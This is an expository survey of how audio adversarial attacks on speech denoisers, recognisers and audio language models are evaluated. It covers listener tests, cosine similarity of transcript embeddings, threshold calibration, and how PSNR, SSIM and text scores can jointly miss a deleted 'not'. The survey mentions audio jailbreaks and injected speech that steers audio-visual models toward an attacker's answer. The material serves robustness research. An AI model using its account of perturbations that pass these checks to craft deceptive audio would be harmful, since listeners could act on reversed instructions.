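A speech denoiser takes in audio and produces audio, so listeners can judge both the attacked input and the output. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tried to make four denoisers turn understandable speech into gibberish. In their listening study, 15 audio and multimedia researchers judged attacks on three of the denoisers, with the perturbation kept 16 dB below a standard masking threshold.

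Each participant transcribed 18 five-second clips: six altered inputs, six denoiser outputs for clean inputs and six denoiser outputs for altered inputs. Participants got almost no words right in the denoiser outputs for altered inputs. Their word accuracy was significantly higher for the other two groups, by at least 46 percentage points. This is much better evidence of a successful attack than a recogniser's transcript, because it shows that people can no longer make out the words.

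The evidence that the altered inputs kept all their words is weaker. Schwarzer and colleagues did not ask anyone to transcribe the unaltered inputs, so the study can't show whether the perturbation itself made listeners miss a few words.

The same people also did an ABX test with 12 pairs of clean and altered inputs and averaged 59% correct. Since this was not significantly above 50%, Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that the noise is generally imperceptible. Their statistical test appropriately allowed for everyone hearing the same clips, but this makes a small effect harder to establish. If all 180 answers had been independent, 59% would have been significant. Scores also varied considerably between people and clips, so some listeners may well have heard the perturbation in some clips.

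Schwarzer and colleagues considered guiding the attack with Whisper's word error rate or with two networks that predict speech quality. These measures worked reasonably well for checking finished clips but badly as objectives for the attack to optimise, because the attack learned to make the denoiser produce noise that fooled the scoring network. So a recogniser's transcript can stop being an independent check once an attack is optimised against it, even if that recogniser was not the original target.

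They guided the attack with the intelligibility score STOI instead, which worked when the aim was to destroy speech. In separate experiments, they tried to make the denoiser output a chosen sentence by raising the output's STOI score against a recording of that sentence and lowering it against the original speech. Some outputs scored above 0.5 against the chosen sentence, which suggested success, but a listener could hear at most a faint, robotic hint of it. This finding comes from informal listening, because the transcription test covered only the attacks meant to produce gibberish.

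## Text-embedding similarity: measuring whether the meaning survives

Text-embedding similarity handles harmless rewording much better than word error rate does, but changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while barely lowering the score.

### From two recordings to one number

A person or a recogniser first transcribes the clean clip and the altered one. A sentence embedder, a language model trained for this purpose, then turns each transcript into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

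cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_D·b_D) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here D is how many numbers each vector has, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose an embedder used only three numbers and gave (2, 1, 2) for the clean transcript and (2, 2, 1) for the altered one. The top of the fraction is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and both vectors have a length of 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. Doubling every number in one vector doesn't change the score, because the cosine depends only on direction.

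A language model produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the embedder has to combine these vectors, most simply by averaging them. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on pairs of faulty French transcripts, checking how often the similarity score picked the transcript people preferred. Across 22 models, averaging all the token vectors matched people's choices 80% of the time, compared with 74% for using the last token's vector alone. The gap almost disappeared in models trained to produce embeddings. A paper that reports a cosine therefore needs to name the embedder and, if it built its own from a general language model, say how it combined the token vectors.

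### Why paraphrases score well

Training usually starts from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or two headlines about the same event. The training program embeds many pairs at once and adjusts the network so that each text a ends up closer to its partner b than to the other texts in the batch. A common version minimises

loss = −ln( e^(cos(a, b)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(a, k)/τ) ),

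where k runs over the partner and the other texts, and τ is a small constant that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in cosine. Partners often have few words in common, so the network learns to give similar vectors to different wordings of one message.

The same procedure does little to make the network sensitive to a "not". Most of the other texts in a batch are about something else, so the topic is enough to identify the partner. People using a search engine often want matching by topic, since someone asking whether a drug is safe also needs to find the warnings. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points out that the standard benchmarks lean towards search, classification and clustering, and that training an embedder harder on negation may make it worse at tasks that depend on topic.

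Tolerance of rewording is an advantage when comparing speech transcripts. *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2021) uses semantic distance, defined as (1 − similarity) × 1,000, with the scaling added for readability. When a recogniser transcribed "I'm eagerly waiting" as "I am eagerly waiting", the word error rate was 67% but the semantic distance was only 3, a similarity of 0.997. Transcribing "hot dogs" as "hotdogs" in a four-word sentence gave a word error rate of 50% and a semantic distance of 0.

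Kim and colleagues also collected 71,000 ratings from people who listened to recordings and judged the transcripts. Word error rate had a correlation of 0.36 with these ratings, while four versions of semantic distance had correlations between 0.47 and 0.59. Even so, a model that predicted the ratings from semantic distance explained only 35% of their variation.

### How one decisive word can vanish

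Imagine a very crude embedder that gives every word its own vector of length 1, with all the vectors at right angles to each other, and averages them. Take a sentence of ten different words and replace one of them with a new word. The two averages have nine words in common, so

a·b = 9/100 and ‖a‖² = ‖b‖² = 10/100,

which gives a cosine of 9/10, or 0.9. It makes no difference whether the new word changes "milk" to "water" or "not" to "now". In a sentence of 50 words the cosine would be 0.98. Inserting a "not" costs even less than replacing a word, because all ten original words are still there, and the cosine is √(10/11), or 0.95. Swapping two words costs nothing, since an average has no order, so "the snake bites the tiger" and "the tiger bites the snake" would score 1.

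This crude embedder can't detect paraphrases either. Replacing four of the ten words with synonyms lowers the cosine to 0.6. When the only changes are substitutions and no word repeats, the cosine is exactly 1 minus the word error rate.

With a real embedder, one word can move the score by much more or much less than the toy calculation suggests. Synonyms have similar vectors, so paraphrases score well, but opposites such as "set" and "cancel" often have similar vectors too because they appear in similar sentences. Each token's vector also depends on the words around it, so a "not" can shift the vectors of its neighbours, and word order matters.

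Kim and colleagues give examples of both. Changing "set an alarm for 7 am" to "cancel an alarm for 7 am" gives a distance of 38, or a similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.83 in the toy. Changing "weekly" to "victory" in a ten-word sentence gives a distance of 473, or a similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.9 in the toy. They picked the second example because it showed one of the largest disagreements with word error rate, so a drop this large is unusual.

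They present the alarm example as a success, and semantic distance does rank the two errors correctly, giving the harmless "set a alarm" a distance of only 0.7. But they also found that users considered transcripts with a distance of about 50 good enough. A researcher who used 50 as a cut-off would accept a transcript that cancels the alarm.

### Negation, numbers, names and swapped roles

The table gives the measured cosine similarity between each of three texts and two versions of it, one that keeps or nearly keeps the meaning and one that changes it.

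| Text | Meaning kept | Meaning changed | Embedder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long sentence on research funding | 0.96 ("may be" becomes "may very well be") | 0.98 (negated) | SONAR |
| Headline on polar bear DNA and obesity | 0.88 (paraphrased) | 0.96 (negated) | BGE base |
| Two-sentence story about an injured bird | 0.755 (reworded, with a new name) | 0.826 (same name, but the man eats the bird) | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small |

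The funding example comes from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026). The polar bear example comes from Cao, who tested it on nine embedders. Eight gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

Single examples can mislead, and Cao's larger test gave more mixed results. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and negated one sentence in each pair. The embedders put the original sentence closer to its partner than to its negation 77% of the time when people had rated the pair almost equivalent, and about half the time when they had rated it only roughly equivalent.

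Li, Michail and colleagues (*Sentence Smith*, 2025) tested 29 embedders on more kinds of change. Their program converted a sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom, altered one part and turned the diagram back into a sentence. They then checked whether the altered sentence's similarity score with the original was at least as high as a true paraphrase's.

| Change to the sentence | Altered version scored at least as high as the paraphrase |
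|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31% |
| Negation added | 29% |
| Roles swapped | 21% |
| Detail removed | 10% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 9% |

These are averages, and results varied a lot by embedder and by collection. Almost every embedder did well on a collection whose paraphrases kept most of the original words, and much worse on one whose paraphrases kept fewer.

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) found a similar weakness with swapped roles inside four general language models, including BERT and Llama 2. Grammatical form affected the cosine similarity between two sentences more than roles did, while people's similarity judgments showed the opposite pattern. These models are not sentence embedders, so the result only suggests where the weakness in embedders might come from.

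Embedders have even more trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The correct answer had the higher cosine similarity 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The embedders did best on numbers such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit numbers. Comparing transcripts may be easier, because the embedder doesn't have to work out that 20 is more than 15. It only has to give "20%" and "5%" clearly different vectors.

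Names can cause the opposite error. The story about the bird comes from *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025), where 13 of 14 embedders rated the version with a changed plot closer to the original than the version with a changed name. The renamed version also used different words, so the name may not explain the whole gap. In a cleaner test, Manchanda and Shivaswamy replaced only the names of people and countries in film summaries. The average cosine similarity between versions of the same plot ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the embedder.

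Manchanda and Shivaswamy regard this sensitivity as a bias because they want to compare plots. It could be useful for audio adversarial examples, since an attack that changes the recipient of a payment has changed the message. It becomes a problem when a transcriber spells an unfamiliar name in two ways, because the score could drop even though the sound hasn't changed.

### When a reversal passes the check

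Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a software guard meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. It did so only when the cosine between their embeddings fell below 0.60. Frias tried 56 changes that broke the meaning, and the guard missed all of them because their cosines were between 0.832 and 0.9997. In one case, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became an instruction to administer it, with a cosine of 0.9608.

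A higher threshold would not have helped much, because fifteen faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, almost the same range as the broken ones. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test answers, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on broken and faithful rewrites) of only 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. The guard did worst on quantities and on changes from "must" to "should", and was closer to chance on negation.

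Averaging over a test set makes such a change even harder to find. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) uses the average cosine between reference sentences and transcripts as its final measure. If 99 of 100 transcripts were perfect and the last one had "administer" instead of "withhold", the average would be 0.9996. It is therefore worth reporting the lowest scores along with the mean.

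Frias argues that the main cause is a confusion between wording and meaning. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it faithfully by changing most of the words, so the reversal looks more like the original on the surface. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that kept the same share of the original words, the two best embedders did much better. They gave a randomly chosen paraphrase a higher cosine than a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The embedder in the guard stayed close to chance.

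This matters for audio because two transcripts of nearly the same recording usually share most of their words, whether or not the differences are harmless. Frias's matched comparison is therefore closer to the task than comparing a free paraphrase with a one-word reversal, and a good embedder might do better on transcripts than the worst examples suggest. The evidence is limited to ten pairs for each combination of wording and meaning, all generated by one language model.

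*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that extra training on artificial examples of negation and hedging significantly improved an embedder's results on negation tests and kept its results on general tests comparable. But a researcher can't assume an ordinary embedder has had this training.

### Calibrating a threshold

A cosine of 0.7 means different things with different embedders. In Cao's data, pairs that people considered almost unrelated scored between 0.2 and 0.8 with most embedders, but between 0.6 and 1 with those from the E5 family. A score that suggests a fairly close match with one embedder may therefore be ordinary for almost unrelated sentences with another.

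The training formula helps explain why. Adding 0.3 to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the loss stays the same. The formula rewards a text for being closer to its partner than to the other texts, but it doesn't push the cosines between unrelated texts towards zero.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* calibrates thresholds for each of the attacker's sentences instead of borrowing them. For "You make me sick", ChatGPT-4 produced six rewordings, including "You disgust me" and "You turn my stomach". The researchers compared each rewording with the original using the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings and an entailment score, which estimates whether one sentence follows from the other. For each measure, they used the lowest of the six scores as the threshold.

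They also checked a few unrelated sentences:

| Attacker's sentence | Compared with | Cosine | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame on you. | Have you no shame? | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Shame on you. | The bus is running late today. | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| You make me sick. | You revolt me. | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| You make me sick. | We need to buy more coffee. | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Both scores easily separate an insult from a remark about buses, but neither comparison includes the harder case of a contradiction, such as "You don't make me sick". Without such contradictions, the researchers could estimate how many good translations a threshold would reject, but not how many translations that reverse the meaning it would accept.

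Setting the threshold at the lowest of six values is also unreliable. A seventh rewording from the same source would have a one in seven chance of scoring below the other six, so the threshold would reject about 14% of valid rewordings on average. One odd rewording can also lower the threshold enough to accept wrong outputs. The reported results suggest that some thresholds were quite permissive. With the quietest perturbation, Italian recordings and German output, the average cosine with the attacker's sentence was 0.23, yet five of the ten attempts counted as successes. Unless some of the failures had negative cosines, the five successes averaged at most 0.47.

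A permissive threshold may be acceptable in that study, which measured whether the translation carried the attacker's message, because a translator can express that message in many ways. The method would be much less suitable for showing that listeners still hear the original words. Their transcripts should match the original almost word for word, but a threshold based on free paraphrases would accept nearly any one-word change, much like the guard that Frias tested.

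The harmless pairs used to set the threshold should look like real transcripts. A researcher could have several people transcribe the same clean clips and collect the ordinary differences in spelling, contractions and small words. The harmful pairs could be the same transcripts with one decisive change each, including altered negations, numbers and names, and swapped roles. The researcher can then measure how often a threshold rejects harmless pairs and how often it accepts harmful ones with that embedder. If the two sets of scores overlap heavily, no threshold will work and the researcher needs another measure.

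The texts' length and word overlap should also match the intended use. In Frias's tests, the best thresholds for pairs with many and with few words in common differed by a median of 0.26. Frias also tried to correct for this by combining the cosine with a measure of word overlap. The combination had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on the texts used to develop the guard test, but 0.53 on texts written in a separate session, so a threshold is worth checking on sentences from a different source.

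### Other ways to compare meaning

BERTScore compares the transcripts token by token instead of using one vector for each. Every token in the altered transcript h is matched with the most similar token in the reference r, and the other way round:

P = average over tokens in h of the highest cosine with any token in r

R = average over tokens in r of the highest cosine with any token in h

F = 2PR / (P + R)

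In the toy example with one changed word in ten, P, R and F are all 0.9, so matching tokens doesn't solve the averaging problem. The individual matches could still help a reader find the changed word.

*Semantic Distance* (2021) proposed evaluating speech recognisers by comparing whole-sentence embeddings, mainly to predict whether a voice assistant would still understand a command. *H_eval* (2022) argued that a measure of meaning alone was not the best choice and combined semantic distance with an error rate for less important words. Kim and colleagues found that a version of semantic distance with BERTScore-style matching correlated better with users' judgements (0.59) than one that averaged the same model's token embeddings (0.52).

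Bañeras-Roux and colleagues found a different ranking of the measures for French. People had read a correct transcript and chosen the better of two faulty ones. The table shows how often each measure gave the better score to the transcript people chose.

| Measure | Cases where all annotators agreed | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 63% | 49% |
| Character error rate | 77% | 60% |
| BERTScore | 80% | 65% |
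| Semantic distance, general language model | 80% | 67% |
| Semantic distance, sentence embedder | 90% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 94% | 79% |

BERTScore and semantic distance did equally well on the clear cases when both used a general language model. Switching to a model trained on whole sentences produced the large gain, so the choice of embedder seems to matter more here than the formula. Word error rate lost accuracy partly because it gave both transcripts the same score in 23% of the clear cases.

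A language model used as a judge reads both texts and answers a question about them. When the task was to choose the better of two bad transcripts, GPT-4.1 did best and the open model Qwen3.5-35B was close behind, with 92% on the clear cases, but the smallest model tested was no better than chance. The judge's lead over the best embedding measure was only a few percentage points. That task differs from deciding whether one word has changed the meaning, so these results don't show how often a judge would miss a reversal of meaning. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) filtered altered clips by a language model's similarity score for their transcripts, using a cut-off based on human judgments.

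Entailment models are better suited to testing meaning. They estimate whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and two sentences with the same meaning should each follow from the other. Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that such a model called contradictions with more than 90% confidence, and two people agreed that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of a sample. This is encouraging, but their program had deliberately changed every sentence, so people would probably have judged most of them changed in meaning even without the model's filtering.

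Frias's results show the risk of trusting an entailment model without checking it. The model ranked a faithful rewrite above a broken one 83% of the time on the first set of instructions, but only 53% of the time on the separately written set. Because the second set was small, its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 71%.

For most audio studies, the safest and simplest method is probably to have a program list the differences between the two transcripts and a person read them. This is feasible because transcripts of a clean clip and a subtly altered one usually differ in only a few places. When there are thousands of clips, a language model or an entailment model can sort the list, as long as someone checks a sample that includes pairs the model accepted.

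### What never reaches the transcript

Comparing texts cannot detect a change that the transcript leaves out. In *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) had a synthetic voice read the same lines in an opposite emotional tone, such as an angry line in a happy voice. Accurate transcripts of the two readings are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1, although a listener could easily take "great, thanks" as gratitude in one and sarcasm in the other.

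Yang and colleagues also report cosine similarities, but these compare a model's replies to the two recordings. For GPT-4o, the average was 0.39 when the tone changed and also 0.39 when the tone stayed the same and the wording changed slightly. Much of the difference between replies could therefore be ordinary variation rather than an effect of tone.

Transcripts also lose emphasis. "I didn't say he took it" can imply that someone else said it or that someone else took it, depending on which word is stressed. Nor does the text show a change of speaker, so the score misses an attack that makes a stranger's request sound like a relative's. If an attack adds a faint second voice, the score can change only if the transcriber writes down what that voice says, and people asked to transcribe the main speaker may leave it out.

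When a listener or a recogniser fills in a damaged word from context, the two transcripts can be identical and score 1, even though part of the word is inaudible. Asking listeners to mark words they had to guess would catch some of these cases.

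## Combining the scores into one verdict

Researchers often report several measures because each one misses changes that another might detect. They can average the scores into one number, require every score to pass its own threshold, or list the scores and let readers judge.

### Averages, thresholds and lists

Suppose an altered clip scores 0.99 on a rescaled PSNR, 0.98 on SSIM and 0.30 on the similarity between listeners' transcripts. The 0.30 suggests that listeners no longer hear the same message, but the average is still fairly high, at 0.76. The geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is lower, at 0.66, but two high scores can still offset a very low one.

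Averaging the scores also requires a common scale, but PSNR has no upper limit. A PSNR of 46 dB becomes 0.92 if divided by 50 and 0.46 if divided by 100. Another method scales PSNR so that the worst attack in a comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. Two attacks at 20 and 30 dB would then score 0 and 1, but adding a third at 0 dB would raise the first attack's score to 0.67 without any change to its audio.

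If every score must reach 0.9, the clip fails because of its transcripts. This rule will also reject some good clips. If each test wrongly rejects 5% of good clips and the errors are independent, three tests together reject 14% of them and nine reject 37%. That is usually acceptable for a claim of imperceptibility. The larger problem is that a faulty clip can pass if every test misses the fault.

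*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), a paper on altered images, lists nine measures instead of merging them, because they can disagree and an attacker can optimise against any one of them. A list keeps disagreements visible, as when Hussain and colleagues reported poor signal-to-noise ratios but good learned image scores for the same audio. But a long list also makes it easy to find a flattering result. If a new attack and an existing one sound equally good, and each of nine measures independently favours one at random, the new attack has a 99.8% chance of winning on at least one measure.

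Makarov and colleagues report whether an attack works separately from whether people hear it. This is better than merging the two, because a merged score could give the same result for a loud perturbation that always fools the machine and a quiet one that rarely does.

### Averages over clips

If 90 altered clips have an SNR of 40 dB and 10 have an SNR of 10 dB, the mean is 37 dB. At 10 dB the noise has about a third of the speech's amplitude, so almost anyone would hear it in those 10 clips. The median is 40 dB, which doesn't reflect those clips at all. Averaging the clips' noise-to-speech energy ratios and then converting the result to an SNR in decibels gives 20 dB. A paper that reports "average SNR" could therefore mean either 37 or 20 dB for the same audio.

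The mean is even more misleading if only the 10 loud clips fool the recogniser. The attack then has a 10% success rate and a mean SNR of 37 dB, but every successful example has an SNR of 10 dB. Audibility scores should therefore cover the successful clips, and the lowest scores should be reported alongside the average.

A curve can show success and distortion together. *RoBIC* (2021), a test suite for image classifiers, defines one that gives the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds within each distortion limit. For the 100 clips above, the share would be 0% with a limit of 40 dB and 10% with a limit of 10 dB. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, also recommends plotting success against perturbation size, and comparing results on each example instead of averages over the dataset.

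The order of combining and averaging also matters. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends finding the worst result for each example before averaging. If ten attacks each fool a different tenth of the inputs, each has a 10% success rate, but every input is vulnerable to one of them. The same reasoning applies to PSNR, SSIM and text similarity. If 90% of clips pass each test, the share that passes all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. If 90% of all clips also fool the machine, as few as 60% may meet all four criteria.

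*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) uses a joint rule for transcription errors. A clip counts as a success only if its word error rate is at least 30% and at least 20 percentage points higher than the clean clip's. Researchers could add limits on audibility to the same rule.

### Random noise of equal energy

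Recognisers make mistakes in ordinary noise, so a high error rate doesn't show that a perturbation's design matters. The simplest control is to multiply random noise by RMS(δ)/RMS(noise) and add it to the same clip. This control has the same SNR and PSNR as the attack, so any difference in the recogniser's errors comes from the perturbation's shape.

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues compared attacks with ordinary noise at the same target SNR, using 918 clips of read speech. The table gives the increase in word error rate, in percentage points, for a recogniser built on the speech model WavLM.

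| Target SNR | Stronger attack | Weaker attack | Random noise | Babble | One competing speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 94 | 84 | 4 | 72 | 100 |
| 10 dB | 83 | 46 | 4 | 11 | 46 |
| 20 dB | 47 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 dB | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 dB | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 20 dB the stronger attack does 47 times as much damage as random noise or babble, so its effect must come mainly from its shape. A high error rate at 0 dB would prove very little, because a competing speaker does more damage than either attack at that level.

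The random noise in the first two rows is a weaker control than it looks. The researchers gave it an RMS of 0.01 and scaled it down only when it exceeded the target. In a clip with an RMS of 0.05, this noise gives an SNR of 14 dB, whether the target is 0 or 10 dB. The paper also reports identical increases for a second recogniser in all 15 combinations of ordinary noise and SNR. Two different models are very unlikely to match this exactly, so some of these figures may be copying errors.

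A speech recogniser's resistance to ordinary noise does not predict its resistance to attack. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial perturbations at 40 dB raised the word error rates of Whisper models by 35 to 89 percentage points. Whisper was much more robust to white noise than a comparison recogniser, but a Whisper model similar in size to that recogniser was about as vulnerable to attack.

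Adding random noise to speech is another way to test the measures, but a measure that passes still needs checking on the perturbations it will score. When Huang and Toda added increasing amounts of random noise to clean speech, UTMOS fell along with PESQ, as it should, but audio optimised against UTMOS could still get misleading scores from it.

White noise has a different mix of frequencies from most perturbations, which could explain part of any difference. Playing the perturbation backwards would be a useful second control because it preserves the perturbation's energy and overall frequency content.

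### Recognisers fine-tuned from a public model

The perturbations that Nafez and colleagues made for four public recognisers also worked on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, 12 systems in all. The next table compares the word error rates of three Polish systems under the perturbation and in babble noise, which had about 16 times the perturbation's energy.

| Recogniser | Clean | Babble at 15 dB | Perturbation at 27 dB |
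|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium | 9.6% | 12.9% | 86.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 12.2% | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| MMS | 8.9% | 15.6% | 84.0% |

This is strong evidence that the perturbation's shape matters, because much louder ordinary noise did far less harm.

The evidence about what listeners would hear is the SNR limit of 27 dB, a STOI of 0.97 and a PESQ of 3.0. The SNR only restates the limit and STOI ignores the quietest frames, so PESQ is the only score that helps much in judging hiss in the pauses, and it is the weakest result of the three.

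Rescaling PESQ from its range of −0.5 to 4.5 to a 0–1 scale gives 0.70, and averaging that with STOI gives about 0.84. Readers could not tell from this average that the words are probably intact but the pauses are probably noisy. Nafez and colleagues instead report the scores separately and state that the perturbations "may be faintly audible during pauses", though they consider them unobtrusive.

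That reading seems right. The energy of their noise varies by only about 5% from frame to frame, so the noise continues through every pause. If the example clip from the earlier sections had such noise at 27 dB, the noise in its pause would be about 7 dB above the recording's own background. These results support the claim that people can use the audio comfortably, but not the claim that they couldn't tell it from the original.

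The researchers also compare eight attacks at what they call equal energy, but they limit the largest change to any sample. An attack that changes many samples by less than the limit therefore has less energy than one that changes every sample by the full amount. On a Polish Whisper model trained to resist attacks, the eight word error rates ranged only from 22.5% to 26.0%, and unequal energy could explain some of that difference.

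### Misleading speech in video soundtracks

In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added synthetic speech to videos, such as a voice naming the wrong object, and tested whether models that process sound and video changed their answers. The speech did not have to be inaudible, so most of these recordings are not audio adversarial examples in the strict sense. But the study shows what can happen when researchers merge several measures of how noticeable a change is.

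They varied the volume, repetition, start time and voice of the added speech. On each of their five measures, a lower value is supposed to mean a less noticeable change.

| Measure | What it tracks | Setting that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| RMS increase | Overall loudness | High volume has the largest increase |
| Whisper target recall | Share of the false answer's words that Whisper transcribes | High volume has the highest recall |
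| Spectral entropy shift | How evenly energy is spread over time and frequency | High volume has the largest shift |
| Spectral flatness shift | How noise-like the sound is | Four repetitions have the largest shift |
| CLAP variance shift | How much a neural network's description of the sound varies over time | Four repetitions have the smallest shift |
| Mean of all five, after normalising | | High volume has the highest mean |

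The mean agrees with three of the five measures, as expected, since those three make up most of it. Flatness and CLAP variance give opposite results for the four-repetition setting. If the researchers rescaled each measure from 0 to 1 across the settings, this setting would get 1 on flatness and 0 on CLAP variance, which would add as much to the mean as two scores of 0.5.

Changes can also cancel out when averaged over clips. For entropy, flatness and CLAP variance, Chen and Ghadiyaram averaged the change over all clips before taking the absolute value. If flatness rose by 0.2 in half the clips and fell by 0.2 in the other half, the reported shift would be zero.

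A small RMS increase can also come from fairly loud added speech, because the powers of the two signals add, rather than their RMS values. At the lowest volume in this comparison, the increase was only 0.004, yet Whisper recovered 51% of the target words. Raising the example clip's RMS from 0.05 to 0.054 requires added speech with an RMS of √(0.054² − 0.05²), or about 0.02, which is only 8 dB below the original.

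A separate study with 16 people suggests how audible these settings were. Across 180 ratings of videos, people reported an added voice at these rates:

| Volume | Noticed a voice | Understood at least some words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| 0.1 | 34.8% | 8.7% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 34.8% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |

The lowest volume in the five-measure comparison was 0.5. The videos differed, so the volumes may not match exactly, but people could probably hear the voice at every volume compared. The measures could show which settings made the voice less prominent, but a low score is not evidence that anyone would miss the speech.

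The researchers included useful controls. On one set of questions, the model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time with random noise, 17% with unrelated speech and 64% when the voice spoke the false answer in full. The paper doesn't state that the three sounds had equal energy, but the gap between 17% and 64% is large, and unrelated speech is a good control for the presence of a voice.

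### One clip that passes all three

High scores on PSNR, SSIM and text-embedding similarity are much stronger evidence that a perturbation is inaudible than one high score, but only if the measures make different mistakes. Suppose an inaudible perturbation is three times as likely as an audible one to pass each test. If the tests were independent, passing all three would multiply the odds of inaudibility by 27. But waveform SSIM with the usual constants largely follows the squared error, as PSNR does, and text similarity doesn't respond to a hiss at all, so the true factor could be close to 3.

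The example clip can show how all three fail together. Let the speaker say "you should not take these tablets with milk" in three seconds, with "not" lasting 0.2 seconds at an RMS of 0.03. The altered version replaces "not" with silence and adds a 0.2-second beep in the pause, at an RMS of 0.01. The mean squared error is

(0.2/3)·0.03² + (0.2/3)·0.01² ≈ 0.000067,

which gives a PSNR of 41.8 dB with a peak of 1. On the waveform, with L = 2, SSIM is about 0.80 where the word was, 0.97 during the beep and 1 elsewhere, so the average is 0.985. A listener would write "you should take these tablets with milk". The crude embedder that averages word vectors gives the two transcripts a similarity of √(7/8), or 0.94, and real embedders have scored some negations even higher.

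The last column places the same three seconds in a 15-second recording of 40 different words, with the same overall loudness.

| Measure | Threshold | 3-second clip | 15-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, peak 1 | 40 dB | 41.8 dB | 48.7 dB |
| SSIM on the waveform | 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Text-embedding similarity | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Both versions pass every threshold, so requiring all three scores to pass is no better here than averaging them. When the speech plays at conversational level, the beep reaches about 51 dB in a nearly silent pause, and the instruction now means the opposite. The longer recording scores better on every measure, even though it has the same beep and is missing the same word.

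An SNR limit of 20 dB would reject the short clip, at 15.7 dB, but accept the long one, at 22.7 dB. Measuring the SNR within the beep, which gives −20 dB, catches both clips, and so does comparing the transcripts, which shows one difference, the missing "not".

If all three scores are high, a reader can reasonably infer that loud noise doesn't run through the whole recording, provided the speech isn't unusually quiet and the paper states its peak value and constants. If people wrote the transcripts, the reader can also infer that most of the words survived. The scores don't show whether anyone would notice the change or act on the wrong instruction.
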